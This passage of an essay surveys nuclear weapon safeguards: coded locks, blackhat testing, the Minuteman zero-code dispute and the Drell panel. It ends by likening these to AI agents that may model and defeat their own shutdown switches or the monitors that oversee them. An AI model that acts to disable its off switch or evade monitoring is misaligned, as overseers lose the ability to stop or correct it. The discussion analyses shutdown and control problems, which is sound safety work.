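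Even with separate funding and managers, assessors who learned ENDS from the same laboratory as the designers may share their mistakes about it. Outside reviewers, such as the panel that the physicist Sidney Drell chaired for Congress in 1990, are in a better position to question the principles themselves. Brewer's 2009 slides also warn that people who check someone else's work expect to find few errors and therefore miss more. Extra checks can also encourage people to take more risks. For example, a factory that adds inspectors may speed up production, and childproof medicine bottles have led to more poisonings.

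### The objection from organization theory

Some scholars of organizations doubt that adding safeguards works as well as the multiplication suggests. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling allows the effects to spread before anyone can stop them. Adding a safety device may make matters worse, because it is another part that can interact with the rest.

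Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used formerly classified archives to apply the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The abstract of a later conference talk, *Limits of safety*, summarizes his case. Redundant safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way for the same reason. In a tightly coupled organization, one failure quickly leads to others. Members of the organization also have interests that limit what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. Sagan calls the first of these "the problem of redundancy" in *On the Brink*, a review for The American Scholar.

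He also gives little weight to the fact that no weapon has detonated by accident. The statistics support him, since confirming one in a million from the record alone would take about 3 million accidents without a nuclear yield, and the official list has 32. Weaver, although he works for Sandia, makes a similar point by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Feynman wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. But the record does not confirm Perrow's theory either. It fits good safeguards, mediocre safeguards with some luck, and a theory that predicts an eventual accident but not its timing.

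Passive design is a good answer to much of Perrow's argument about hardware. A locked shutter and a capacitor that melts easily do not exchange signals or depend on an operator, so they have few ways to interfere with each other. Designers even benefit from tight coupling when they put a weak link next to a strong link so that the same heat reaches both. A second strong link in series can only block energy that the first has let through. It may turn the weapon into a dud, but it is unlikely to raise the chance of an accidental detonation unless it opens a new path around the barrier.

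It does not answer the objection completely, because the factory can also introduce a hidden common cause. If a supplier used the wrong material in a batch of capacitors, many weapons could lose their thermal protection at once while still working normally. Strict control of materials and regular sampling of the stockpile are meant to catch such errors. Both depend on people doing their jobs well, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that organizational factors play a role in almost all accidents.

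High-reliability theory holds that well-run organizations can handle dangerous technology safely. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists its main recommendations, including leaders who put safety first, constant training, local authority to respond to danger, and learning from near misses. Another is redundancy through independent channels, but Sagan disputes whether the channels really are independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the theory's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The theory's advice about learning is sensible, but Brumleve's recalled memorandum shows how an organization can resist unwelcome lessons even when it later acts on them.

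Sandia's engineers accept much of Sagan's argument about redundancy. Weaver writes that true independence becomes harder to achieve as designers add complexity, and Brewer lists common-mode failure among the reasons people overestimate independence. Their best reply is to use only a few safety-critical parts and make them passive. This works well inside the weapon but helps much less with the crews, maintenance procedures and command systems around it, which cannot be reduced to a few passive parts, so Sagan's objection remains strong there.

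## Permissive action links: control against unauthorized people

Strong links and weak links protect a weapon against accidents. People who want to detonate it deliberately can read the manual, watch a crew at work, or study a stolen weapon at length. The unique signal is unclassified and would barely delay them.

The best-known protection inside the weapon against unauthorized people is the permissive action link (PAL). The Department of Defense defines it as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone inserts a prescribed code. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) lists the people a PAL has to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure, and allies, who were the original reason for the device.

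### American bombs on allied aircraft

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe but lacked the political support to keep a large enough army there. It relied on nuclear weapons instead, and planned for allied forces to deliver some of them. Wider deployment began in early 1960. An allied pilot might fly the weapon, but Americans were supposed to keep custody of it, and only the President could authorize its use.

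In December 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, went to Europe to see how the United States controlled its nuclear weapons there. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, accompanied it as scientific adviser. In the best-known story from the trip, the visitors found an allied aircraft on a runway, loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. American control consisted of an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

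One published version places the airfield in either Germany or Turkey, so the details may be unreliable. But Stevens confirms the trip and says the committee returned very critical of the custody arrangements. Its members wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of a National Security Archive text.

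Agnew already knew of a possible remedy. Earlier in 1960, Leon Smith and Don Cotter of Sandia had briefed him on a switch invented by their colleague Don Wilkes. It was a substitute for the environmental sensing device in demolition charges, and it responded to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens notes that the pulses formed a code, though not in the cryptographic sense. Agnew saw that the same switch could solve the custody problem, because a pilot sitting above an American bomb could not arm it without the code. On 5 January 1961, Los Alamos and Sandia proposed to the Atomic Energy Commission that it put a small coded receiver deep inside each weapon to keep arming circuits open until the right signal arrived.

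John F. Kennedy became President two weeks later. By 6 April he had issued a presidential directive on protecting nuclear weapons in Europe from unauthorized use. It is National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 36 in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*. Three secret studies followed within a year, and some recommended no new hardware, on the view that guards were enough. A group under retired general Earle Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, but wanted more done to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. According to OpEdNews, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the group had not concentrated on weapon security.

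The armed services also objected to the device's original name, which was "Prescribed Action Link" according to Stevens and "Prohibited Action Link" according to Bellovin. They insisted on "Permissive", which suggests that officers are being given permission rather than treated with suspicion.

*Secret Memorandum from Jerome Bert Wiesner, Science Adviser to President Kennedy* (Wiesner, 1962), dated 29 May, set out several options for weapons overseas, with a cost and a completion date for each. Wiesner acknowledged that the locking equipment had limitations, but he expected it to give "further (and probably decisive) protection against individual psychotics" and to deter unauthorized use by military forces that held the weapons during a crisis or a battle. His wording implies that the equipment would probably stop an individual but might only make a military unit hesitate.

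Kennedy chose the fifth option in NSAM-160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), dated 6 June. It commits the government to procure the devices for all nuclear weapons already sent or still to be sent to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". The congressional complaint had been about allies, but the order covered American units too. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work. On 22 March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project top priority for resources.

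Meanwhile, Sandia's engineers had been showing the equipment to officials in Washington. They carried the control boxes and their batteries, which weighed about 25 pounds, as hand luggage on the daily flight from Albuquerque.

### Codes and limited tries

A PAL holds open a switch that must close before the weapon can arm. People elsewhere, who do not have the weapon, keep the code that closes the switch. When they release the code, the crew enters it through equipment connected to the weapon, and the switch closes if the code is correct. This unlocks the weapon but does not arm it. In a weapon with modern safety features, the strong links must still receive their own signals.

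Both a PAL and a safety switch interrupt the arming path, but Sandia kept the hardware separate and had different departments develop it. Stevens explains that the two should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, because an aircraft can crash at any time before that. A PAL should close as soon as possible after a proper order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A shared switch would have to sacrifice one of these aims.

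Too many wrong codes lock or disable the weapon. If there are N equally likely codes and the device allows k different guesses, the chance of a correct guess is

P = k/N

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an intruder limited to ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the right one. Ten is only an illustration because the real limits are not public. Without a limit, someone entering one code per second would try all million in less than twelve days. With ten guesses, the chance of success is 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit code and 1 in 100 billion for a twelve-digit code.

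Sandia's safety engineers would not trust this kind of calculation for accidents, because stray signals may not be random. The people who set a PAL's code, however, can choose it at random. Ten guesses then have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, no matter how an intruder chooses them. The calculation depends on the code being random and staying secret. The launch code of eight zeros that Bellovin reports for American missiles would not have been random.

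A limit on guesses could also lock out the rightful crew. Typing errors alone are unlikely to do this. If a crew mistypes one code in ten, independently each time, the chance of ten errors in a row is one in 10 billion. Receiving the wrong code is a greater danger, because the crew will carefully enter the same wrong code every time and may ruin the weapon.

Published accounts describe five categories of PAL, lettered A to F with no E, which followed a generation of plain combination locks:

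| Category | Digits in the code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination locks | 3, later more | Two people could each hold half of the combination |
| A | 4 | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews operated with a portable device |
| B | 4 | Operation from an aircraft cockpit; crews could check the code, change it or relock the weapon; later models limited the number of tries |
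| C | 6 | A longer code, with limited tries as standard |
| D | 6 | Several codes in one device, for unlocking, training or disabling the weapon |
| F | 12 | A much longer code, and disablement after repeated failures |

Accounts of the categories differ. Some list a five-digit code for Category A, and many omit Category C, which may have been a late version of Category B.

Category D brought the biggest change in how commanders could use the locks. Because each device accepted several codes, a single transmission could unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Crews could also practise with a training code that produced a realistic response but did not unlock anything. The Department of Defense says that most modern American PALs include this kind of multiple-code switch.

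### Making a forced weapon useless

A longer code does not stop someone from bypassing the lock. Bellovin says that bypassing the early PALs was possible, though difficult, and that some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. The markings helped only if unauthorized people could not get the manuals, and control over the manuals worried Stevens. He wrote an appendix to an October 1961 joint report by the three weapons laboratories on how much design detail the manuals for two hydrogen bombs contained and how many copies the military would distribute.

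Marvin Gustavson of Livermore wanted the same report to go further and recommend research on making weapons more resistant to tampering. Stevens, who was coordinating the text for Sandia, tried to tone this down because the subject was extremely sensitive with the armed services. Sandia gave in after Gustavson replied that he had already toned it down as far as he was going to, and that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if Sandia kept pressing.

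Livermore's scientists assumed that anyone with enough time and skill can defeat a lock. According to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), they gave up the idea of an indestructible lock in 1961 and tried instead to make the weapon unusable if anybody interfered with the PAL. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. NSAM-160 helped, because Kennedy also wanted the laboratories to develop more advanced devices, including mechanisms that would make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the link. By mid-1963 the commission had moved this work to Sandia. Stein and Feaver say the protection went into weapons with Category D and F devices.

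The intruder might still get past the lock, but the weapon would no longer work. A weak link works on similar reasoning, since it also protects by failing. Protecting against fire is easier, though, because the fire itself triggers the protection, whereas intruders choose what to do to a weapon and will avoid anything they know will disable it.

Protection against unauthorized people therefore has to detect interference and respond to it. The Department of Defense describes an *active protection system* that senses attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. In Brewer's terms this is an active feature, so it can miss an intrusion or trigger when nothing is wrong. Sandia's safety engineers had rejected a self-destruct mechanism for accidents partly because it would have scattered plutonium. The use-control engineers had less choice, because no passive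 part reliably fails when the person handling the weapon has bad intentions.

A separate *command disablement system* lets someone who expects to lose control of a weapon choose to make its essential parts inoperable without an explosion. Soldiers in Europe previously had only cruder methods. In the 1960s they were to attach explosive charges to stored weapons and detonate the charges just before the enemy arrived, or, as a last resort, burn the weapons with fuel. On a tour of the sites, Stevens admired how efficiently the troops drilled for this, and later thought about the collateral damage that destroying a whole store would cause.

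A disabled weapon still has value to a thief because the nuclear material is still inside. Stevens defines command disablement as making one or more parts inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". The delay gives guards and recovery teams a chance to get the weapon back.

Designers also had to find out whether use control worked. Stevens says it differed from all of Sandia's earlier work because nobody had written a specification to test against. A strong link has to survive a certain temperature, but no standard defined what an intruder might try or how the weapon should respond. In 1963 Sandia set up a group to play the adversary. Its members were called "blackhats", the designers were "whitehats", and the exercise was "blackhatting", which was much like what is now called red teaming in computer security. Sandia also hired two outside firms as blackhats until late 1965,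 because its own staff were so specialized in nuclear weapons that they might all overlook the same things.

The safety assessors at Sandia came to insist on independence from the designers. But in the early blackhatting, a designer and his most effective critic worked in the same division, and Stevens concludes from this that knowing the technology very well may matter more than independence. Both seem necessary, because an outsider may question an assumption that insiders share but will not find a mechanism's flaws without understanding how it works.

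A failed attack by the blackhats is much weaker evidence of security than a furnace test is of safety. A capacitor that melts at 300°F in a furnace will also melt at 300°F in a crash, but the next intruder may have an idea that the blackhats did not. Sandia National Laboratories' *Safety and Security* says that the laboratory now uses "threat-independent design principles" because threats keep evolving. Its safety engineers did something similar when they stopped listing possible accidents, but they could rely on physical limits that hold in every fire. It is less clear what comparable limits would hold for every intruder.

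### What outsiders can know

Official documents establish that PALs exist, that they work by code, and when Kennedy ordered them. The Department of Defense also confirms that some weapons can disable themselves and that not every weapon has every feature. It does not say which weapons have which features, and the mechanisms are classified. Bellovin, who never held a security clearance, spent years studying declassified papers and library loans, and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

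Bellovin inferred two principles from the unclassified literature on strong links. One is that a PAL should interrupt something that every weapon of its type needs in order to detonate. The other is that the vital secret should not be inside the device, so that nobody can learn how to arm a weapon by taking its lock apart. The second principle explains how a government can leave a locked weapon in a place it does not fully trust, because the knowledge needed to use the weapon is kept elsewhere. Some proposals for licensing AI chips have the same structure, with a chip that stops working unless someone elsewhere renews its permission. Bellovin's inference is plausible, but a lock has to recognize the right code somehow, and the public record does not show how PALs do this without giving the code away.

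The strongest public claim about PALs also comes from outside the laboratories. Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with a stolen weapon, a set of its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. That may well be true of the newest devices. Outsiders can follow the argument for a weak link from two published temperatures, but they have no way to follow the argument for this claim. Admiral Gerald Miller, testifying to Congress in 1976 about an earlier generation of PALs, said only that they reduced the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

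The secrecy has also encouraged speculation. At a retirement event for Gus Simmons, who had led Sandia's blackhats, a former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said that NSAM-160 had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s, a decade before academics published it. Simmons agreed. Bellovin looked for the connection but found nothing in NSAM-160 that called for public-key cryptography, and PAL codes are far too short for any known version of it. He suspects that the agency may have invented digital signatures to prove who had sent an order, but he leaves the question open.

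### Unlocking a weapon and ordering its use

A PAL code *enables* a weapon, making its use physically possible, while an order to attack *authorizes* the crew to use it. Bellovin points out that the President does not carry PAL codes. He carries a card with codes that prove his identity, and the briefcase known as the "football" holds attack messages. The PAL codes are kept in encrypted form at air bases and are moderately widely distributed.

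The PAL code and the authentication of orders guard against different failures. If a crew receives a genuine order but no PAL code, the weapon stays locked and the "always" requirement fails. If someone gets the PAL code without an order, the weapon will unlock, because it can check only the code, not whether the person entering it is authorized. Only other people can then stop its use. Crews therefore need a way to tell a real order from a forged one, and Miller told Congress that a coded authentication accompanies the order nearly all the way down to the weapon.

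The separation also lets commanders unlock weapons early without giving permission to use them. The PALs in the weapons on alert B-1 bombers were unlocked before take-off, but a second lock, in the aircraft, kept the crews from using the weapons until an authorization code arrived by radio. The Department of Defense calls such arrangements *system coded control* and says that land-based missile crews also need a transmitted code.

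For decades, the Navy's submarine missiles carried no PALs at sea. A launch instead required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. There were reasonable arguments for this, since no foreign soldiers had custody of the missiles and an enemy was unlikely to capture a submerged submarine. The original reason for PALs, that American bombs were kept at foreign airfields, hardly applied. Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs, but the Navy activated them only when the weapons came ashore.

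Communication was the other difficulty. Radio waves of extremely low frequency can reach a submerged submarine, but Bellovin gives their data rate as one bit per minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it that way would take about 40 minutes. Other frequencies carry data faster, but requiring a code from shore still adds a message that has to get through during a nuclear war. Submarines are the part of the force meant to survive an attack, but they could not fire their missiles if the attack killed the people who held the codes.

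Relying on the crew means that people, instead of a hardware lock, prevent an unauthorized launch. A captain who wants to start a war has to persuade or deceive most of the ship's company, which is hard, but a crew that is convinced the order is real can launch. The Soviet Union generally preferred this kind of protection. It declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, and kept a system in which the military, the KGB and a political officer watched one another. The American Navy, however, had added a use-control system to its submarine-launched missiles by 1997, and its crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch.

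## What the safeguards cost and how slowly they were adopted

For decades the Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles because a missing code could have stopped an authorized launch. The other services raised similar objections to other safeguards. These objections had merit, because any switch that can block an accident can also block an attack. Money also caused friction, since the laboratories designed the safety features but the services often had to pay for them. Stevens recalls that when Sandia finished its improved control box for nuclear bombers in the late 1950s, the services at first declined to fund its installation.

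### The Army's objection to another switch

The dispute over environmental sensing devices (ESDs) in the W49 missile warhead was partly about whose equipment would arm it. The Army's Picatinny Arsenal was responsible for the adaption kit, which connected the warhead to the Army's Jupiter missile and already sensed the missile's flight to determine when to arm. Sandia wanted to add switches that would close during re-entry. Captain Samuel Skemp, an Army project officer, objected that they might interfere with the kit at a critical time. In Weaver's simpler account, the Army claimed that another switch would hurt reliability.

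Sandia had promised to develop the warhead's electrical system in seven months and had no time to argue, so its engineers turned the switches around so that they responded to the launch. This did not fully resolve the Army's objection, because a switch that fails to close at launch also produces a dud. According to Stevens, the Army never accepted that ESDs were necessary. Sandia had no formal authority over arming systems, and the devices went into the warhead because an Air Force safety group endorsed them.

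### A safety device that produced duds

The services' fears came true in the W47, the warhead of the Navy's first Polaris submarine missiles. One of its safety devices was a wire that a mechanism had to pull out before the warhead could work. According to published accounts, the wire tended to break as it was pulled if the warhead had been stored for a while. For a time, much of the missile submarine fleet carried defective warheads.

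Stevens tells what may be the same story, although he does not name the warhead and blames friction instead of a broken wire. A physicist at the Livermore laboratory designed the first mechanical safing device in a hurry, and Sandia's engineers arranged its production. They tested it in ordinary air, but the inside of a stored weapon contained no oxygen. Without oxygen, the sliding metal surfaces became harder to move, and the spring-driven motor was too weak to move them. Routine tests of stockpiled weapons revealed the fault. The repair was costly, and Stevens says the Navy was slow to forgive the laboratories.

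A common-cause failure of this kind threatens the "always" requirement as well as the "never", because it undermines the usual argument that planners can make up for a dud by sending a second weapon. If one warhead in a hundred fails, independently of the others, two warheads aimed at the same target will both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a shared flaw disables half of them at random, two will both fail one time in four, and planners would need seven per target to bring the chance that all of them fail below one in a hundred.

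### Locks in Europe and eight zeros

Coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), spread slowly even after President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands. In 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Installing the remaining locks took about two more years. Even in 1981, according to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical combination locks, the oldest kind.

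Installing a lock also did not guarantee that anyone would use it. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the US Strategic Air Command had quietly set the launch locks on its Minuteman missiles to 00000000. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, recalled that the crew's checklist included making sure nobody had accidentally dialled any other digit. Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as Secretary of Defense, learned this from Blair decades later and said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

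The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked whether the story was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In a June 1973 technical manual, the normal setting of the eight code switches is 00000000. Its launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch, but none for entering a code first. In the March 1978 manual, the crew has to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes removing the enable code from the launch control centres to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

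Both sides may be literally right about the zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the enable switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. If the equipment already held that code, and the zeros were only a switch position, the Air Force could truthfully deny that the code was 00000000. But the official history supports Blair's more important claim that before 1977 a crew needed no outside code to enable its missiles.

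The official history also gives a staffing reason for the change. The Strategic Air Command wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, and needed something to compensate for having only one person awake. Blair adds that the command was trying to save money by employing fewer crews. He had also been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks since leaving it in 1974, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article on the danger of terrorists seizing a launch site. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) credits that article with prompting the official response. The two explanations are compatible, but the passage Blair quotes gives only the staffing one.

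Bellovin argues that Blair was wrong to call the Minuteman lock a PAL. A PAL is part of the weapon and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier, whereas the Minuteman lock controlled the missile's launch. A thief who removed the warhead would have left that lock behind. The Minuteman lock's all-zero setting therefore does not show that the PALs on weapons in Europe were open too. The setting does not surprise Bellovin, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction might prevent the use of nuclear weapons in a war.

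A lock whose combination every crew knows barely reduces reliability, but it gives almost no control. Blair believes the Strategic Air Command deliberately chose this because it worried more about blocked orders than about unauthorized launches. (Operators of an AI agent may be similarly tempted to disable a shutdown mechanism that keeps interrupting useful work.) Minuteman crews now depend on codes from the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

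### Twenty years to reach half the stockpile

Sandia's engineers had worked out the main ideas of Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) by 1970. Weaver says that almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed changes to implement them fully, and that the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to take such expensive measures. ENDS therefore spread mainly as new weapons replaced old ones. In 1990 only half the stockpile had it.

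The pace of improvement therefore depended more on when a weapon was due for replacement than on how dangerous it was. One example is the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers. Crews kept these bombers on the ground, loaded and ready to take off, so a fire or crash could involve live weapons. Stevens, who warns that his account is opinionated, says that by 1989 Sandia had been concerned about the missile for some 15 years.

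Early in 1988 Bob Peurifoy, by then a vice president of Sandia, asked the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme to arrange a briefing on the older weapons for senior officials, but received no reply. Sandia's president then raised the matter with the department's undersecretary, who agreed that it was serious, but the officials below the undersecretary exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive. A review led by Gordon Moe, an outside contractor, concluded that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government dealt with the issues. In 1989 Sandia's president softened a final letter of concern and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had proposed, but nobody answered it.

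According to Stevens, luck broke the deadlock. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague in New Mexico, and Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and said he would see Watkins soon. The department then hired Moe to brief Watkins and Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Sandia's managers at first refused to approve the trip, partly because the laboratory's president wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting.

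The Pentagon official responsible for atomic matters required the next study of the missile to estimate specific probabilities. The Energy Department had long maintained that such a weapon's behaviour in an accident was too unpredictable for such estimates. When the study appeared in July 1990, its numbers supported the Energy Department's earlier judgment that the missile was not safe enough, so the dispute over method had taken up more time but made little difference to the conclusion.

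By then the dispute was public. *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May that all the weapons were safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim in their own testimony. Cheney had the missiles taken off the alert bombers in June and made the ban permanent in December.

### The Drell panel

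In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the group, which included John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their report to the committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), came out in December with a classified annex. Stevens considers it the first broad public account of how the country kept its nuclear weapons safe.

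The panel was concerned with accidents, or abnormal environments. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from the report, describes the danger as a detonation that might scatter plutonium or "even generate a nuclear yield". New three-dimensional computer models had shown that the older two-dimensional ones could be dangerously misleading about such accidents. The panel's first priority was to equip every weapon in the stockpile with ENDS.

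ENDS does not stop a crash or fire from setting off the explosive directly, so the panel also favored *insensitive high explosive*, which is very unlikely to detonate by accident. It wanted all bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft to have this explosive and a *fire-resistant pit*, which can hold molten plutonium long enough for firefighters to put out a fire. Insensitive high explosive might have prevented the contamination at Palomares.

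Insensitive explosive has a cost in performance. Pound for pound it contains only about two-thirds as much energy as the ordinary kind, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier. The panel examined this trade-off in the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. In 1983 the government had chosen ordinary explosive for it. The warheads also sit close to a rocket motor whose propellant can itself detonate. Marsh (1993), in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy, lists what the panel thought the safer explosive would have cost. The Navy could have accepted one of three reductions:

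- a modestly lower yield for each warhead
- perhaps 10 percent less range
- seven warheads per missile instead of eight

A 10 percent loss of range would have had a larger effect on the targets a submarine could reach or the area where it could operate, but none of the three would have made the missile useless. The panel acknowledged that there is no clear answer to how safe is safe enough, and asked for a judgment based on careful analysis and adequate data. In its annex, the panel noted serious gaps in the data on the Trident arrangement.

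### The panel's critics

Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, agreed with the panel about the W88 but disagreed about several other points. Marsh compares their positions:

| Issue | Drell panel | Kidder |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests to develop safer warheads | Many readers took the report to rule out a test ban for the foreseeable future | A small number of tests over about five years would be enough |
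| Fire-resistant pits | Add them to all existing bombs and air-launched cruise missiles | Not necessary in all of them |
| Flying nuclear weapons in peacetime | Did not propose a ban | Ban it |
| Weapons with separable components | Possibly a practical way to make weapons much safer | Doubtful, and likely to make the stockpile less dependable |
| Trident warheads | Concerned about the W88 | Equally concerned about the older W76, of which the Navy had far more |

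Kidder's proposal to ban peacetime flights would have reduced the number of accidents without changing any weapon. His point about the W76 is also persuasive, since the panel's concerns about the W88 applied to both warheads.

The Air Force argued that adding safety features could create new risks. In its August 1991 response, it accepted that fire-resistant pits had some benefit for weapons on alert aircraft. But it rejected adding them to weapons that already had ENDS and insensitive explosive, because it judged that the extra handling, transport and assembly would be more dangerous than leaving the weapons alone. The objection is sensible in principle, but whether it holds depends on how the risk of the extra work compares with the risk of a fire, and Marsh's summary of the response includes no figures.

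The Navy's cheaper remedy was to attach the W88 warheads only after the Trident missile was in its launch tube. It had been loading missiles onto submarines with the warheads already attached, so dropping a missile could have set off the motor beside them. Marsh thinks the change dealt with most of the safety concerns about the W88, and the panel had noted that it would remove the danger during loading. But the protection depends on crews following the procedure, and it does not change what the warhead would do in a fire.

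Marsh also objected more broadly that the panel's question was too narrow. He asked whether reducing the risk of a nuclear detonation from one in 100 million to one in a billion was worth it if the necessary tests led Russia to resume its own. A 1992 law allowed up to 15 tests for safety improvements before the end of September 1996, but only for warheads that would stay in service. President Clinton then extended the testing moratorium. In 2014 Weaver still listed the moratorium among the limits on what designers could improve.

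Much of the improvement came from retiring old weapons. In the mid-1990s, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories, reported that retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns. Retiring weapons that lack modern safety features can quickly raise the share that have them, without modifying any weapon. If half of 100 weapons have ENDS and the government retires 40 of those without it, the share with ENDS rises from 50 to 83 percent.

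### Current rules and new hardware

The numerical limits of 1968 still apply to every American nuclear weapon. According to the 2020 edition of the Department of Defense's handbook, modern requirements also call for two independent strong links in each firing set and for a person to enter the intent signal, which the weapon may not store. Designers weigh other safety features against performance, and some weapons still cannot use insensitive explosive because of its weight and bulk.

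Alongside the four standards in the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the Energy Department has its own rules for work on nuclear explosives. Stevens reproduces the department's five standards of 1996. One required staff to minimize the chance of an accident, and another the chance that an accident would lead to a fire or an explosion. The other three covered deliberate misuse, security and unauthorized detonation. Dick Brodie of Sandia had proposed rules that addressed both prevention and mitigation because military officers complained that their accident-prevention measures did not count towards meeting the old rules. The 2020 handbook cites a later edition of the Energy Department's order, 452.1E.

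The weapons themselves have changed more slowly. The W76-1 warhead was the first with the newer strong links and weak links, according to Weaver, and the B61-12 bomb was to follow. The B61-12 programme left out more substantial safety improvements because of their cost and development time. The long gap between new designs also made later work harder. Sandia lost experienced staff after the early 1990s, and when work on the W76-1 began in the mid-2000s, its engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices.

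By 2012 few specialists seemed worried about accidental detonation. Weaver cites a workshop that year at which participants were generally more concerned about cost, command and control, and security, including cyber security. One said they did not lose sleep over safety. That confidence may be justified, but Weaver points out that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe.

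Sandia is now working on a possible replacement for some of the complicated mechanical hardware. *Developing new and improved safety technology for nuclear weapons* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2026) describes a project called Time-Resolved Elastodynamic Discrimination, or TRUE-D, which uses new materials to help control the signals and power that operate a weapon. Sandia calls it a reliable alternative to "more complex mechanical safety systems". That description fits strong links, although Sandia does not use the term. Sandia aims to make safety systems cheaper and quicker to develop, and the government plans to integrate the technology into future systems.

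Sandia has flown TRUE-D hardware on SkyFox, an experimental test vehicle, and reports promising results. A successful flight is mainly evidence that a device works in normal environments. Any replacement for a mechanical strong link will also need good evidence that it stays locked when an accident damages it.

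## Shutting down and correcting an agent that models its safeguards

A nuclear weapon does nothing to defeat its own safeguards. Once a crew locks the weapon, it stays locked until something external unlocks it. An AI agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, may act to defeat its safeguards. If it can predict what its off switch will do, it can take that into account when choosing its actions.

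### Three opponents

A safeguard can face an accident, an outsider, or the system that it guards:

| | Accident | Outsider | Guarded AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of the safeguard | None | Whatever the person can find out | Possibly the full design |
| Position | Anywhere | Outside, without the code or authorized access | Inside, with the access its work requires |

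Unlike a fire, a thief who fails to defeat a weapon's strong link can try another method. A permissive action link guards against this by requiring a code that is kept away from the weapon. An AI agent can also try other methods, and it may already have much of the access that the thief lacks. For example, an agent that maintains a company's software may need permission to edit files on the same computers that run the program monitoring it.

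Many AI systems are not in this position. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its operators' ability to switch it off and no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. Thornley contrasts it with an imaginary agent that knows about its off switch and can disable it. Whether that agent shuts down also depends on what the agent wants. "Wants" and "knows" are shorthand, since the argument requires only that the agent act as if it had goals and beliefs.

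### A tiny probability and a search

The one in 17 million chance of matching a strong link's 24-event unique signal applies only to a source that is not trying to match it.

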